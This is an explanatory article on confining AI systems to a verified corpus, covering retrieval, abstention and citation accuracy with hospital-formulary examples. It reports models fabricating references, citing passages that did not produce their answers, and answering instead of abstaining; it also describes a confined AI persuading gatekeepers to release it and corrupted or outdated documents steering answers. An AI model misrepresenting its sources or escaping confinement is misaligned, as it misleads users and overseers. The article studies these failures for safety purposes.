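# Restricting AI outputs to a verified corpus as a safety strategy, and its limits

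## What restricting an AI to a verified corpus means

Restricting an AI system to a verified corpus is a safety strategy in which developers let the system output only what a fixed collection of texts already contains. Someone has read these texts and approved them as a source of answers. A hospital might use its pharmacy's drug handbook, and a railway might use its book of fares. In its simplest form, the system answers a question by copying a passage from the corpus. It abstains, or declines to answer, if no passage answers the question.

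The most familiar harm the strategy targets is invented facts. AI systems sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as truths, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, lists legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents and a reduced fare for bereaved passengers that no carrier offered. A system that could only copy from a verified list of fares could not have invented that fare. The strategy also targets dangerous advice, which may contain nothing invented. In one study cited in the report, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. With a verified corpus, patients see only sentences that a pharmacist or doctor has already read.

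The strategy could also limit manipulation, or influencing people without their full awareness or understanding. In a trivia experiment described in the same survey, participants' beliefs about the right answer moved by 17 percentage points after interacting with AI systems and by 9 points after interacting with other people. A system that cannot write its own sentences should lose much of this influence, although it still selects which sentence to show.

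Developers can reduce these harms in other ways, such as further training and filters, but none of these rules them out. Ji, Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs*, concluded that even the most advanced controls could not guarantee that a model would never produce an undesirable output. The 2026 survey still found no combination of methods reliable enough for critical domains. Restriction to a corpus looks more promising in this respect because it makes the set of possible outputs finite and readable. If a system can only abstain or output one whole sentence from a handbook of 5,000 sentences, a team of pharmacists can read every possible answer before patients use it.

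### How a language model produces text

Most systems of this kind run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it calculates for each token the probability that this token comes next. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into text: it picks a token, appends it, runs the model again on the lengthened text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product over its steps:

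P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

A language model can state things without referring to a source by drawing on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) calls this store parametric memory. The paper gives an example from BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters. Given the words "The Sun", BART completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises* with no document to copy from. Because parametric memory is stored as numbers, nobody can approve it sentence by sentence.

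A restriction can act on what the model reads, on which tokens it may emit, or on what reaches the user. In retrieval confinement, which acts on what the model reads, a search program adds passages from the corpus to the question, and the developer instructs the model to answer only from them. The passages influence every factor in the product above, but tokens that parametric memory makes likely remain possible. In constrained decoding, a program blocks every token that would break a stated rule before the model picks the next one. The rule might require the answer so far to match a stretch of the corpus. A runtime shield is a separate program that inspects the model's answer, without changing how the model generates it, and allows, blocks or replaces it before the user sees it.

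### Five properties of an answer

Suppose a hospital keeps a formulary, a handbook of the drugs it uses, and the entry for one drug reads: "The usual adult dose is 10 mg. Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment." Both sentences are true, and a pharmacist has approved them. A nurse asks the system what dose to give an adult patient with renal impairment (poorly working kidneys). The system replies "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." and cites where that sentence appears in the entry.

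This reply is the wrong answer because it lacks suitability for the question. A nurse who acts on it gives this patient twice the dose that the formulary prescribes. The reply still has verbatim membership, meaning that the output string occurs exactly in the corpus. Its attribution, the link between a claim and a named place in the corpus, is correct because the words appear at that place. It has support because the cited passage, read in context, entails the claim. The claim is also true.

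Other replies to the same nurse break the five properties apart in other ways.

| Reply, and the sentence it cites | Verbatim membership | Correct attribution | Support | Truth | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." (cites the 10 mg sentence) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "10 mg" (cites the 10 mg sentence) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment." (cites the 10 mg sentence) | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
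| "Reduce the dose to 50 mg in renal impairment." (cites the same words in a misprinted edition) | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| "Give this patient 5 mg." (cites the 5 mg sentence) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment." (cites the 5 mg sentence) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The bare reply "10 mg" shows why support needs a careful definition. The string appears in the corpus at the cited place, but as an answer to the nurse it means that this patient's dose is 10 mg, which the entry contradicts. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) provides a test for such cases. The test first replaces a statement s with its explicature, the full statement that the words express in their context. It then asks whether a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" for a given passage P. In the paper's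 example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The statement to test is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released.

By this test, "10 mg" fails and "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." passes, because the longer sentence includes its own qualification and needs context only for the name of the drug. One can object that a nurse in a hurry will also read the longer sentence as a statement about this patient, so it should fail too. The objection has some force, because the line between support and suitability depends on how much of the reader's inference counts as part of the claim. The table uses the narrower reading, in which support concerns only what the words state.

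Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude truth from their test. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to separate measures. In a verified corpus, the people who approve the texts judge their quality in advance, so a misprint they miss passes every later comparison with the corpus. Rashkin and colleagues also interpret each statement relative to a time. A dosing sentence that was true on the day of approval can become false when medical advice changes, even though it still appears verbatim in the corpus and its attribution and support are unchanged.

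Nobody can check a passage's suitability in advance, because it depends on the question and the patient. The pharmacist approved the 10 mg sentence without knowing either. In these systems, a search program or a language model reads the question and matches it to a passage, so the restriction does not remove the need to trust one of them.

### From Oracle AI to document-grounded assistants

The idea of making an AI safer by limiting it to answering questions predates current language models. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an Oracle AI as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They had in mind a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, whose goals might be flawed.

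*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to *Thinking inside the box*, gives a reason to prefer an Oracle to an AI that acts on its own. Groups with opposed values would each want a different autonomous AI, but they could all agree that a safe Oracle stays confined and answers questions accurately. The paper also states that confinement alone does not make an Oracle safe, because its answers can persuade or trap the person who reads them. It cites experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and persuaded a human gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts.

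One remedy in that paper is to narrow the channel, in the extreme case to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". A verified corpus instead restricts the channel's content. The system may answer at length, but only in words that someone else wrote and a checker approved. The argument from agreement is somewhat weaker here, because people who agree on what an accurate answer is can still disagree about which texts belong in the corpus.

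Today's document-grounded assistants, which answer questions from a supplied set of documents, owe more to a second line of work that had little to do with confinement. To get better answers from a language model, Lewis and colleagues supplied it with passages from Wikipedia, which they had split into 21 million 100-word chunks. They called this method retrieval-augmented generation. When the models wrote clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, human evaluators judged the version with retrieval more factual than BART alone in 42.7% of cases and less factual in 7.1%.

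However, the model could use the passages without being limited to them. On a standard set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. A system that could only extract words from the passages would have scored zero on those questions. Some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages and others from parametric memory, but the score does not separate the two. Lewis and colleagues counted the result as an advantage, but a hospital that wants only approved statements would have to count even a correct answer from parametric memory as a failure of the restriction.

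Later designs moved back towards copying. The software developer Simon Willison describes Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting, a pattern in which software copies quotations from the source documents to accompany each answer, so the model cannot garble them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a similar ready-made feature. Its software splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to the model with the user's question, and the model writes a response that cites particular sentences. The model still writes the text around the citations in its own words, so such an assistant is grounded in its documents but not confined to them.

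### Guarantees and error rates

A guarantee holds for every output a system can produce, as long as its stated assumptions hold, whereas an error rate is a frequency measured on a sample. The 19% figure for medical questions with potentially harmful answers is an error rate. It describes how some models did on some questions, and they may do better or worse on others.

The documentation for Anthropic's *Citations* contains a claim of each kind. Because software extracts the cited text from the documents, Anthropic describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to them. Its claim that the feature also improves citation quality is based on evaluations. The distinction matters to the nurse because the 10 mg reply would come with a valid pointer.

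Verbatim membership is the easiest of the five properties to guarantee. A program compares the proposed answer with the corpus, character by character, and blocks it if there is no match. This guarantee assumes only that the program is correct, that it searches the file the pharmacist approved, and that nothing alters the answer between the check and the screen. The program can also guarantee correct attribution if it records where it found the string. The record is necessary because "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." may well appear in the entries for a dozen drugs.

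No exact test exists for support, because none can settle whether one piece of ordinary prose entails another. Developers who want to check support automatically need a judge, meaning a model or classifier that decides, with some error rate, whether an output has a given property. People are not a perfect standard either. Trained annotators in the studies by Rashkin and colleagues reached moderate to high agreement, depending on the task. Suitability is at least as difficult to judge, and truth depends on how carefully people approved the corpus.

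Some results fall between a guarantee and a measured rate. Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, derived an upper bound on the risk of a model's outputs that holds with a chosen probability. A judge scores each output, and the risk is 1 minus the score it assigns to the label "safe". One runs the system on N calibration examples, takes the average risk, and enlarges it to allow for chance. If the judge finds no risk at all in the calibration examples, their formula reduces to

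bound = 1 − δ^(1/N)

where δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound comes to about 0.3%. If one reads the score as the chance that an answer is unsafe, a hospital that puts 100,000 questions a year to the system could receive some 300 unsafe answers without exceeding the bound, after a spotless calibration.

The bound also depends on the assumptions of its statistical method, chiefly that later questions come from the same mix as the calibration examples. If a hospital opens a kidney ward the following month, the mix changes. Kang and colleagues also bound risk only as the judge scores it. Their examples of unsafe categories are violence, sexual content and group hate, and training a judge to detect those would not teach it to flag "The usual adult dose is 10 mg."

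## Confining the model to retrieved documents

In retrieval confinement, people choose and check the texts, software splits them into indexed pieces, and a search program fetches the pieces that best match the question. The model then writes an answer from those pieces, or abstains if they do not contain one. Later stages rarely catch errors from earlier ones, because the errors reach them looking like ordinary text.

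### What checking the texts establishes

When a pharmacist approves a formulary, the hospital knows that a competent person read the text on a certain date and judged it correct. That approval can lapse even if the text doesn't change.

When a journal retracts an article, often because of serious error or fraud, copies in other collections do not change. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine free AI tools about 15 retracted articles. When asked for an overview of an article's topic or for relevant literature, the research tool SciSpace presented the retracted article without a warning in 8 of the 15 cases. Two other research tools, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so in 6 cases each, and ChatGPT 5, a general assistant, did so in 3. The researchers suspect that the research tools rely on static databases that miss later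 retractions, though their test could not settle the cause.

The model is unlikely to identify a retraction that the check missed. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. Depending on the model, 82% to 88% of the answers were that the article had not been retracted. A hospital therefore has to compare its corpus with a retraction database regularly.

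Outdated documents are harder to detect, because no single database lists them. Doctors once routinely prescribed beta blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals from medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. They retested each model on the questions it had answered correctly unaided, this time supplying one genuine but outdated document. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly but got 74 of them wrong after reading the outdated document.

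Instructing a model to rely on the retrieved document makes it more likely to abandon a correct answer when the document is outdated. Outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers without the instruction and 66% with it. For a Qwen model, the rates were 37% and 75%. Confining a model to retrieved documents depends on an instruction of this kind, so it makes the model rely more on the whole corpus, including outdated pages.

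Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. They showed models the same old document twice, dating the question before the advice changed and then after. The dates alone changed the answers only slightly. When the text stated the date the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A hospital could add such a statement to each outdated entry, but someone must first notice that the advice has changed.

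Two approved texts can also contradict each other. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes two guidelines from 2023 that give opposite advice on empagliflozin, a diabetes drug, for patients with reduced kidney function. A hospital could approve both in good faith. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues tested five models on medical questions and found that contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent.

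Models often don't mention such conflicts. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 309 questions accompanied by documents that disagreed. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, recognized the conflict in 44.3% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 18.5%. All 13 did better on questions whose prompts included explicit rules for handling evidence, such as citing both sides of a conflict. Even so, it is safer for the people who approve the corpus to look for contradictions themselves, because they can decide which text prevails.

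Approval directly protects against only one threat, planted documents. An attacker must either get a false text past the checker or alter a file after its approval, and software can detect a later change by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with that of the approved copy. If false text does reach the model, little prevents it from affecting the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studied passages altered after retrieval, so it did not test how easily an attacker could plant them. In one comparison, the model received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered most of the questions correctly without any passages. The paper concludes that under this instruction the model relies on the passages instead of its own knowledge, so that knowledge does not counteract a corrupted passage.

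Asking the model to watch for false passages may not help. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that prompting failed to make small models abstain when the correct answer in a genuine passage had been replaced with a plausible wrong one.

### Splitting, indexing and searching

A formulary is too long to hand to the model with every question, so software first cuts it into pieces called chunks. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* that a chunk must be large enough to keep its context but small enough to match a question precisely. A cut in the wrong place can do harm. If it falls between "The usual adult dose is 10 mg." and "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment.", the search may fetch the general rule without its exception.

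Developers often let neighboring chunks overlap to reduce this risk. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) used 600-token chunks with a 120-token overlap and retrieved ten per question. Their sources were the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and Luxembourg's civil code in French. The code's articles are short, so one chunk often covered several. Only 24% to 35% of the chunks retrieved from the code supported any part of the reference answer.

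The search program then ranks the chunks. Keyword search commonly uses a formula called BM25, which adds up a score for each word w of the question:

score = sum over w of rarity(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length / average length))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the chunk, and k and b are constants that the developer sets. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and a long chunk scores lower than a short one with the same matches. BM25 finds exact terms well, but it doesn't match "kidney failure" in a question to "renal impairment" in a chunk.

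Embedding search addresses this gap by using a neural network to turn the question and each chunk into lists of numbers, or vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The program ranks chunks by the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. In an example from Oche and colleagues, a question about "financial earnings" can retrieve a chunk about "quarterly revenue". Many systems combine both methods, and some add a re-ranker, a slower model that processes the question and each candidate together and reorders the list.

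Searching by similarity of meaning does not always find the right law. In the GDPR tests by Das and colleagues, the chunks that BM25 retrieved supported 82% to 86% of the claims in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for the embedding model E5. The civil code results were less clear, with E5 at about 80% throughout and BM25 at 65% in two sets of runs and 91% in two others. The choice of language model should not affect what the search finds, so something else probably differed between those runs.

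Neither method checks whether a text is still in force. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a drug approval is still valid. The search finds the approval, which closely matches the question, but misses the later recall notice, which uses different words. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that when a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions match a question about it almost equally well. It cites a system that tracks versions and answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for plain retrieval. The owner of a verified corpus can delete a superseded formulary entry, but a law library may have to keep an old version of a law because it can still govern events that took place while it was in force.

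Even good search misses some answers. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game *Minecraft*, which they split into 11,612 chunks. A search combining BM25 and embeddings ranked the target chunk in its top five for 91.0% of 700 answerable questions. That figure probably overstates how well the search works, because they had already discarded questions whose answers a broader search failed to find.

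Semantic search also doesn't signal when an answer is missing. A web cache reports a miss when it lacks a page, but a semantic search always returns its top-ranked passages, even when the answer lies outside its index (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*). The model therefore has to detect that the passages don't contain the answer.

### Why an instruction gives no guarantee

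The instruction to use only the passages reaches the model as more text in front of the question. The model still gives each token i a score z(i) and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^z(i) / (sum of e^z(j) over all tokens j)

The softmax function gives every token with a finite score z a positive probability, because e^z is always positive. An instruction to use only the retrieved documents can therefore make an unsupported sentence very unlikely, but not impossible.

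A developer can remove randomness by always choosing the most probable token, so that each question has one fixed answer. Guaranteeing that the retrieved passages support that answer would still require a proof covering every question a user might ask. No exact test for support exists, so such a proof cannot even be stated.

Tests can therefore yield only error rates. Even the 147 runs without a failure in *In RAG We Trust?* give only an upper bound on the failure rate. If we treat the runs as independent, the formula from the previous section puts that bound at 2%, again with δ = 0.05. The bound applies only to questions and passages of the same kind as those tested.

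Whether a model declines to answer depends heavily on the kind of passage it receives. Chen and colleagues told 12 small open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. Many of the passages were on the right subject but omitted the fact needed to answer the question. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient. The two experiments used different models, but the passages likely explain much of the gap, because a missing answer is more obvious in an off-topic passage than in one on the right subject. Search programs select for passages on the right subject.

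### Misreading the passages: evidence from law

A model given the right passage can still misstate it, because the model writes the answer in its own words. Given the formulary entry "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment", it might write that patients with kidney disease should take 5 mg. Some kidney diseases do not impair kidney function, so the paraphrase covers patients whom the entry does not. Quoting the entry verbatim avoids this error but introduces others.

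Some of the most detailed measurements come from law. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools that used retrieval and found errors in about one in six queries. Das and colleagues report a range of 17% to 33% across tools, and say the most common failure is citing a real source that does not support the answer. The tools have had time to change since then, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

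*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) gives a more detailed count. It covers eight systems, each combining BM25 or E5 with one of four language models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and the others from around 2024, so none represents the best systems of late 2026. The systems answered 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about the Luxembourg civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert validated them.

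Software split each answer into minimal factual statements, or claims, and compared them with the reference answer and the retrieved chunks. A claim counted as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor any chunk entailed it. The claim-level rate is the share of an answer's claims that are hallucinations, averaged over answers. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucination. A stricter count includes only claims the software labeled contradictions.

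| System | GDPR: claims | GDPR: answers | GDPR: answers, strict | Civil code: claims | Civil code: answers | Civil code: answers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4o | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
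| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4o | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers thus contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The rates per claim are much lower. Answer length explains most of the difference, since an answer with more claims has more chances to include an unsupported one. On the GDPR, BM25 with GPT-5 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, 24% of answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, which is close to the observed 20.1%.

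The strict figures deserve little weight. The strict rate counts only contradicted claims, while the ordinary rate counts both unsupported and contradicted ones, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet it is higher for four of the eight systems on the civil code, which means the two rates cannot rest on the same comparison. The software was also poor at recognizing contradictions. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's, the expert agreed with only 2.6% of the contradictions it had labeled for the GDPR and 24.2% of those for the civil code.

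The ordinary rates are weak in a different way, because they leave out many possible misreadings. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the reference answer entailed 49.6% of the system's claims. Another 47.5% were missing from the reference answer, but the software judged that a relevant chunk entailed them. Irrelevant chunks accounted for 1.4%, and only the remaining 1.5% counted as hallucinations. Across the eight systems, the share of claims missing from the reference answer but traced to relevant chunks ranged from 19% to 49%.

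Das and colleagues interpret these claims as signs that models misread relevant passages or generalize too far from them. Some probably are, but a claim that a passage actually entails is supported by definition, and a long answer will include correct details that a shorter reference answer omits. The category mixes such details with misreadings that the software wrongly classified as faithful paraphrases. The true rate of misreading could be well above the hallucination rate, but it can't be determined from these data.

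Questions with a false premise pose a special problem for a confined model. One question in the benchmark asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, though the GDPR has no such requirement. The search will return passages about assessments, but none is likely to state that no registry exists, because laws seldom list what they do not require. The model must infer that the premise is false from the lack of any mention of a registry.

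The benchmark had only 13 questions of this type. On the five about the civil code, every answer from BM25 with Mixtral contained a hallucinated claim, while BM25 with GPT-5 made no such error on any of the 13. Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 questions written by an independent legal expert. On the false-premise questions in this set, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 30.8% of answers about the GDPR and 32.3% of answers about the civil code. E5 with GPT-4o did best, at 11.5% and 6.5%. It also had the lowest overall rates on the expert's questions, 4.2% and 8.5%, so the ranking of the leading systems depended on who wrote the questions.

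### Whether models abstain when they should

A confined model should abstain if the passages do not answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes this condition precise by defining a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The plausible answer does not have to be true, so a misprinted formulary entry that reads "50 mg" is sufficient context for a wrong dose.

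Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the context was sufficient to answer each question, after it had matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They found that when the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. The models also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of these cases, sometimes from parametric memory and sometimes by a lucky guess between two options. Under strict confinement, these correct answers also count as failures because the context didn't support them.

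Adding passages made the models abstain less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is justified because the passages make some questions answerable, but not all of it is. Chen and colleagues quote a result from the same work in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

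Later models still abstain too rarely. Miao and colleagues took questions from business systems and paired 227 of them with documents that were on topic but insufficient to answer them. Of the 13 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer most often, in 42.7% of cases, while the weakest declined in 6.6%. Explicit rules for handling evidence had helped all the models with conflicting documents, but they significantly improved refusals in only two. This is probably because a contradiction appears in the text, whereas to detect a gap the model must work out what information the answer requires and find that it is absent.

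Thakur and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, with 27 models. The test included 300 questions that the corpus could not answer, about items that appeared on the *Minecraft* wiki only after the corpus date. The models could also use their own knowledge, so this was not strict confinement, but the researchers found no evidence that any model had learned the new facts in training. On average, the models correctly declined to answer 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. When a model could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed. Extra searches bring in more passages that look relevant, and a model can mistake one for an answer.

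Differences in how the studies measured abstention may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that retrieval makes models abstain less. Joren and colleagues counted abstentions over all questions, including those that the passages answered, while Thakur and colleagues counted them only where abstaining was right. The models' behavior without passages also differed. The *Minecraft* models guessed freely, so retrieval could help them more.

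Individual models varied widely around these averages. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from 2026, abstained correctly on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions while attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash abstained correctly on about 70%, and Qwen3-Next on 13.0%. Neither size nor release date was significantly associated with the rate. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a newer model will abstain more reliably, and has to test the one it plans to use. The test included only smaller versions of the commercial models.

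Some models denied the existence of things that were missing from the corpus. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armor gives 0 points of protection because the game has no such item. The armor gives 4 points, but it was added to the game after the date of the corpus. With one search, such denials made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions. In a hospital, the same error could lead a nurse to believe that a newly introduced drug does not exist.

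Training can make models more cautious, but it can also make them decline answerable questions. One small model, Trust-Align 3B, abstained correctly in 89.3% of cases, up from 35.7% before the training. However, it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, a loss of coverage that few users would accept.

Developers can instead have a separate program judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question. Chen and colleagues built a scorer called RINSE, which reads the question and the passages before the model writes an answer. It checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model treats the passages together as sufficient. In pairs of one sufficient and one insufficient case, RINSE gave the sufficient case the higher score 83.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A frontier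 model that judged sufficiency directly scored 78.4%. Such a scorer is useful as a filter, but it also makes errors.

### How the errors combine

The stages multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the corpus contains the answer to 95% of a hospital's questions, that the search finds it in 90% of those cases, and that the model uses it correctly in 92% of the cases where the search found it. The share of questions with a correct and supported answer is then

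0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79

Each stage looks good by itself, but about one question in five does not get a correct answer from the corpus. Out of 1,000 questions, the corpus lacks the answer to 50, the search misses it for 95, and the model misuses the right passage for 68, which leaves 787 answered correctly.

If the model abstains at the *Minecraft* test's average rate of 56.4%, it declines 82 of the 145 questions without a sufficient passage and answers the other 63 with no support from the passages. Together with the 68 answers that misuse a passage, that makes 131 faulty answers. Perfect abstention would remove the 63 but not the 68, because in those 68 cases the model had the right passage and no reason to decline.

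## Citations that misstate where a claim came from

Citations can help readers catch faulty answers that the earlier stages let through. A nurse who doubts a dose can check it against the cited entry. But this check reveals only some of the four ways a citation can fail.

| Failure | Answer and citation | What the nurse finds |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment," citing a renal dosing supplement that the hospital never published | Nothing to open |
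| The source does not support the claim | "Give 5 mg to any patient with kidney disease," citing the drug's entry | The entry mentions only renal impairment |
| The source supports the claim but did not produce it | "Reduce the dose to 5 mg in renal impairment," recalled from training, citing the drug's entry | The entry agrees |
| The source is unsuitable for the question | "The usual adult dose is 10 mg," for a patient with renal impairment, citing that sentence | The sentence agrees, but the next one gives an exception |

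If a model recalls the right dose from parametric memory and cites an entry that agrees, the nurse still gets the right dose. This becomes dangerous when the entry changes. If the hospital lowers the renal dose from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, a model that takes its answer from the entry will give 2.5 mg, while one that answers from memory may still give 5 mg and cite the revised entry.

### Sources that do not exist

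Models that cite from memory often invent the source. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title matched no paper in four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. The task was unusually hard because 50 of the 69 missing references were fabricated ones that had appeared in published papers. A model could still have named a real paper on the subject or declined. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

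Models also got the details of real papers wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, only 51.7% listed the authors correctly. In the rest, the model typically gave the right first author and made up the others.

Systems with web search invent sources too. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses led to no page and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. Most of these pages probably never existed, though the archive misses some real ones. A research agent that cited 113 addresses per question had the highest rate.

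A closed index prevents citations to sources that don't exist. The index is a finite list of passages, each with an identifier, and software rejects any citation whose identifier is not on the list. The software should also fill in the title and authors from its own records, because a model writing them could get them wrong.

The list can't prevent the other three failures, because a valid identifier only shows that the passage exists. Whether the passage supports the claim depends on how the two relate, whether the model drew the claim from that passage depends on what happened inside the model, and whether the information is suitable depends on the patient.

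Fabricated references can also enter the corpus inside approved texts. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit of 97.1 million references that found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but the fabrications cluster. Topaz and colleagues, who ran the audit, mention a paper on urinary surgery with 18 fabricated references out of 30. A system that draws on such a paper could repeat its false references while correctly citing the paper itself.

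### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citations that are correct from citations that are faithful. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The document is among those the system retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
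- The document had a causal influence on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. The model might cite the first document because it agrees with its answer, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. It might also cite the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, which makes that citation both incorrect and unfaithful. When the model cites the first document, nobody can tell from the output alone whether it used the document.

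Some systems write an answer first and then search for a passage to support it. Their citations can't be faithful, because the passage had no influence on the answer. A model that has the passages in its context and writes its answer and citations together may cite faithfully, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give grounded answers, for post-rationalization. They copied a short phrase from one of its answers, appended it to a passage that offered no evidence for the claim, and asked the same question again. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if the passage was random, and in 57% if the model had earlier marked the passage as relevant but not cited it.

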